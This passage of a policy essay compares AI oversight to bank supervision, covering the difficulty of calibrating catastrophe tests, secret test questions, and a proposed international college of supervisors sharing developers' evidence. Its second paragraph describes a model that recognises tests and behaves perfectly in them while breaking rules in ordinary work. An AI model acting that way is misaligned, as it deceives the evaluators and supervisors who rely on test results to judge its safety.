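Loans go bad every year, so a bank supervisor can compare predicted losses with actual ones and improve the formula. AI evaluators cannot do this for catastrophes, because AI has not yet caused any and waiting for enough of them to calibrate a test would be unacceptable. Evaluators would have to learn from smaller incidents, which may have different causes.

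A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of ordinary tasks. If it recognises 60% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, it will break the rules in only 4% of all tests. A bank that shrinks its balance sheet for one day distorts its figures in a similar way, but its managers know they are doing it, while an AI developer may believe that 4% is the model's true rate.

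Inspecting without notice helps a supervisor assess the bank but may not help with the model. A supervisor would learn more by comparing test results with records of the model's ordinary work, where the 10% should be visible. The companies hold those records and the tools for studying a model's internal activity. Because of the measurement problem, exchanging test scores is less useful and direct access to evidence is more important.

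Hassabis also wants the standards body to write tests that developers have not seen, which would make it harder to train a model specifically to pass them. But his plan would eventually require a model to pass before release, and developers that lost a year's sales because they failed a secret test would probably sue, as American banks did over the Federal Reserve's models. The body could publish its methods and sample questions, keep the real questions secret, and let developers appeal to independent experts who had seen them.

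### An arrangement that might work

The following sketch is an inference from the financial cases, and none of the writers above proposes it in this form.

1. The country where a developer has its head office passes a law of the kind Wills describes. The supervisor can demand records, including those of unreleased models, and can delay a release. A compulsory levy pays for it.
2. For each of the largest developers, this home supervisor runs a small college of foreign authorities. To join, an authority needs a secrecy law of similar strength and enough expertise to understand the evidence. A country's reliance on the developer's models counts in choosing members, even if the developer earns little there.
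3. The college starts by sharing incident reports, which are easier to compare than test scores and most obviously useful to everyone. Members read the most sensitive material on the home supervisor's premises and take away only conclusions.
4. Every year the college gives the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* a public statement on each developer by name. It lists the tests, who ran them, what access they had and whether the results crossed an agreed threshold. The IMF's table of who ran each stress test is a good model.
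5. A few panel members may check the statement against the evidence, under the same secrecy rules as the college.

The first step could take years. In the meantime, developers could change their contracts with evaluators such as METR to let the evaluators brief named foreign institutes. This would cost little and would show whether foreign governments found the evidence useful, although the developers could end the arrangement at any time.

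The weakest point is the home government, which would nearly always be the American one. It would have to create a power it has so far avoided creating, then share the results with countries it wants to stay ahead of. It would have the most reason to withhold the most alarming findings, because a model that can break into foreign networks could be useful to its own spies even though it endangers its allies.

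If it classified such a finding, the rest of the college would receive only the reassuring results. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that, in their own scheme, officials may classify a record's content but never its existence. This would partly solve the problem, because college members would at least know that something was missing and could ask about it. A government that ignored this rule would face few penalties. Its partners could threaten to keep its developers out of their markets, but they would lose the use of the best models if they did.
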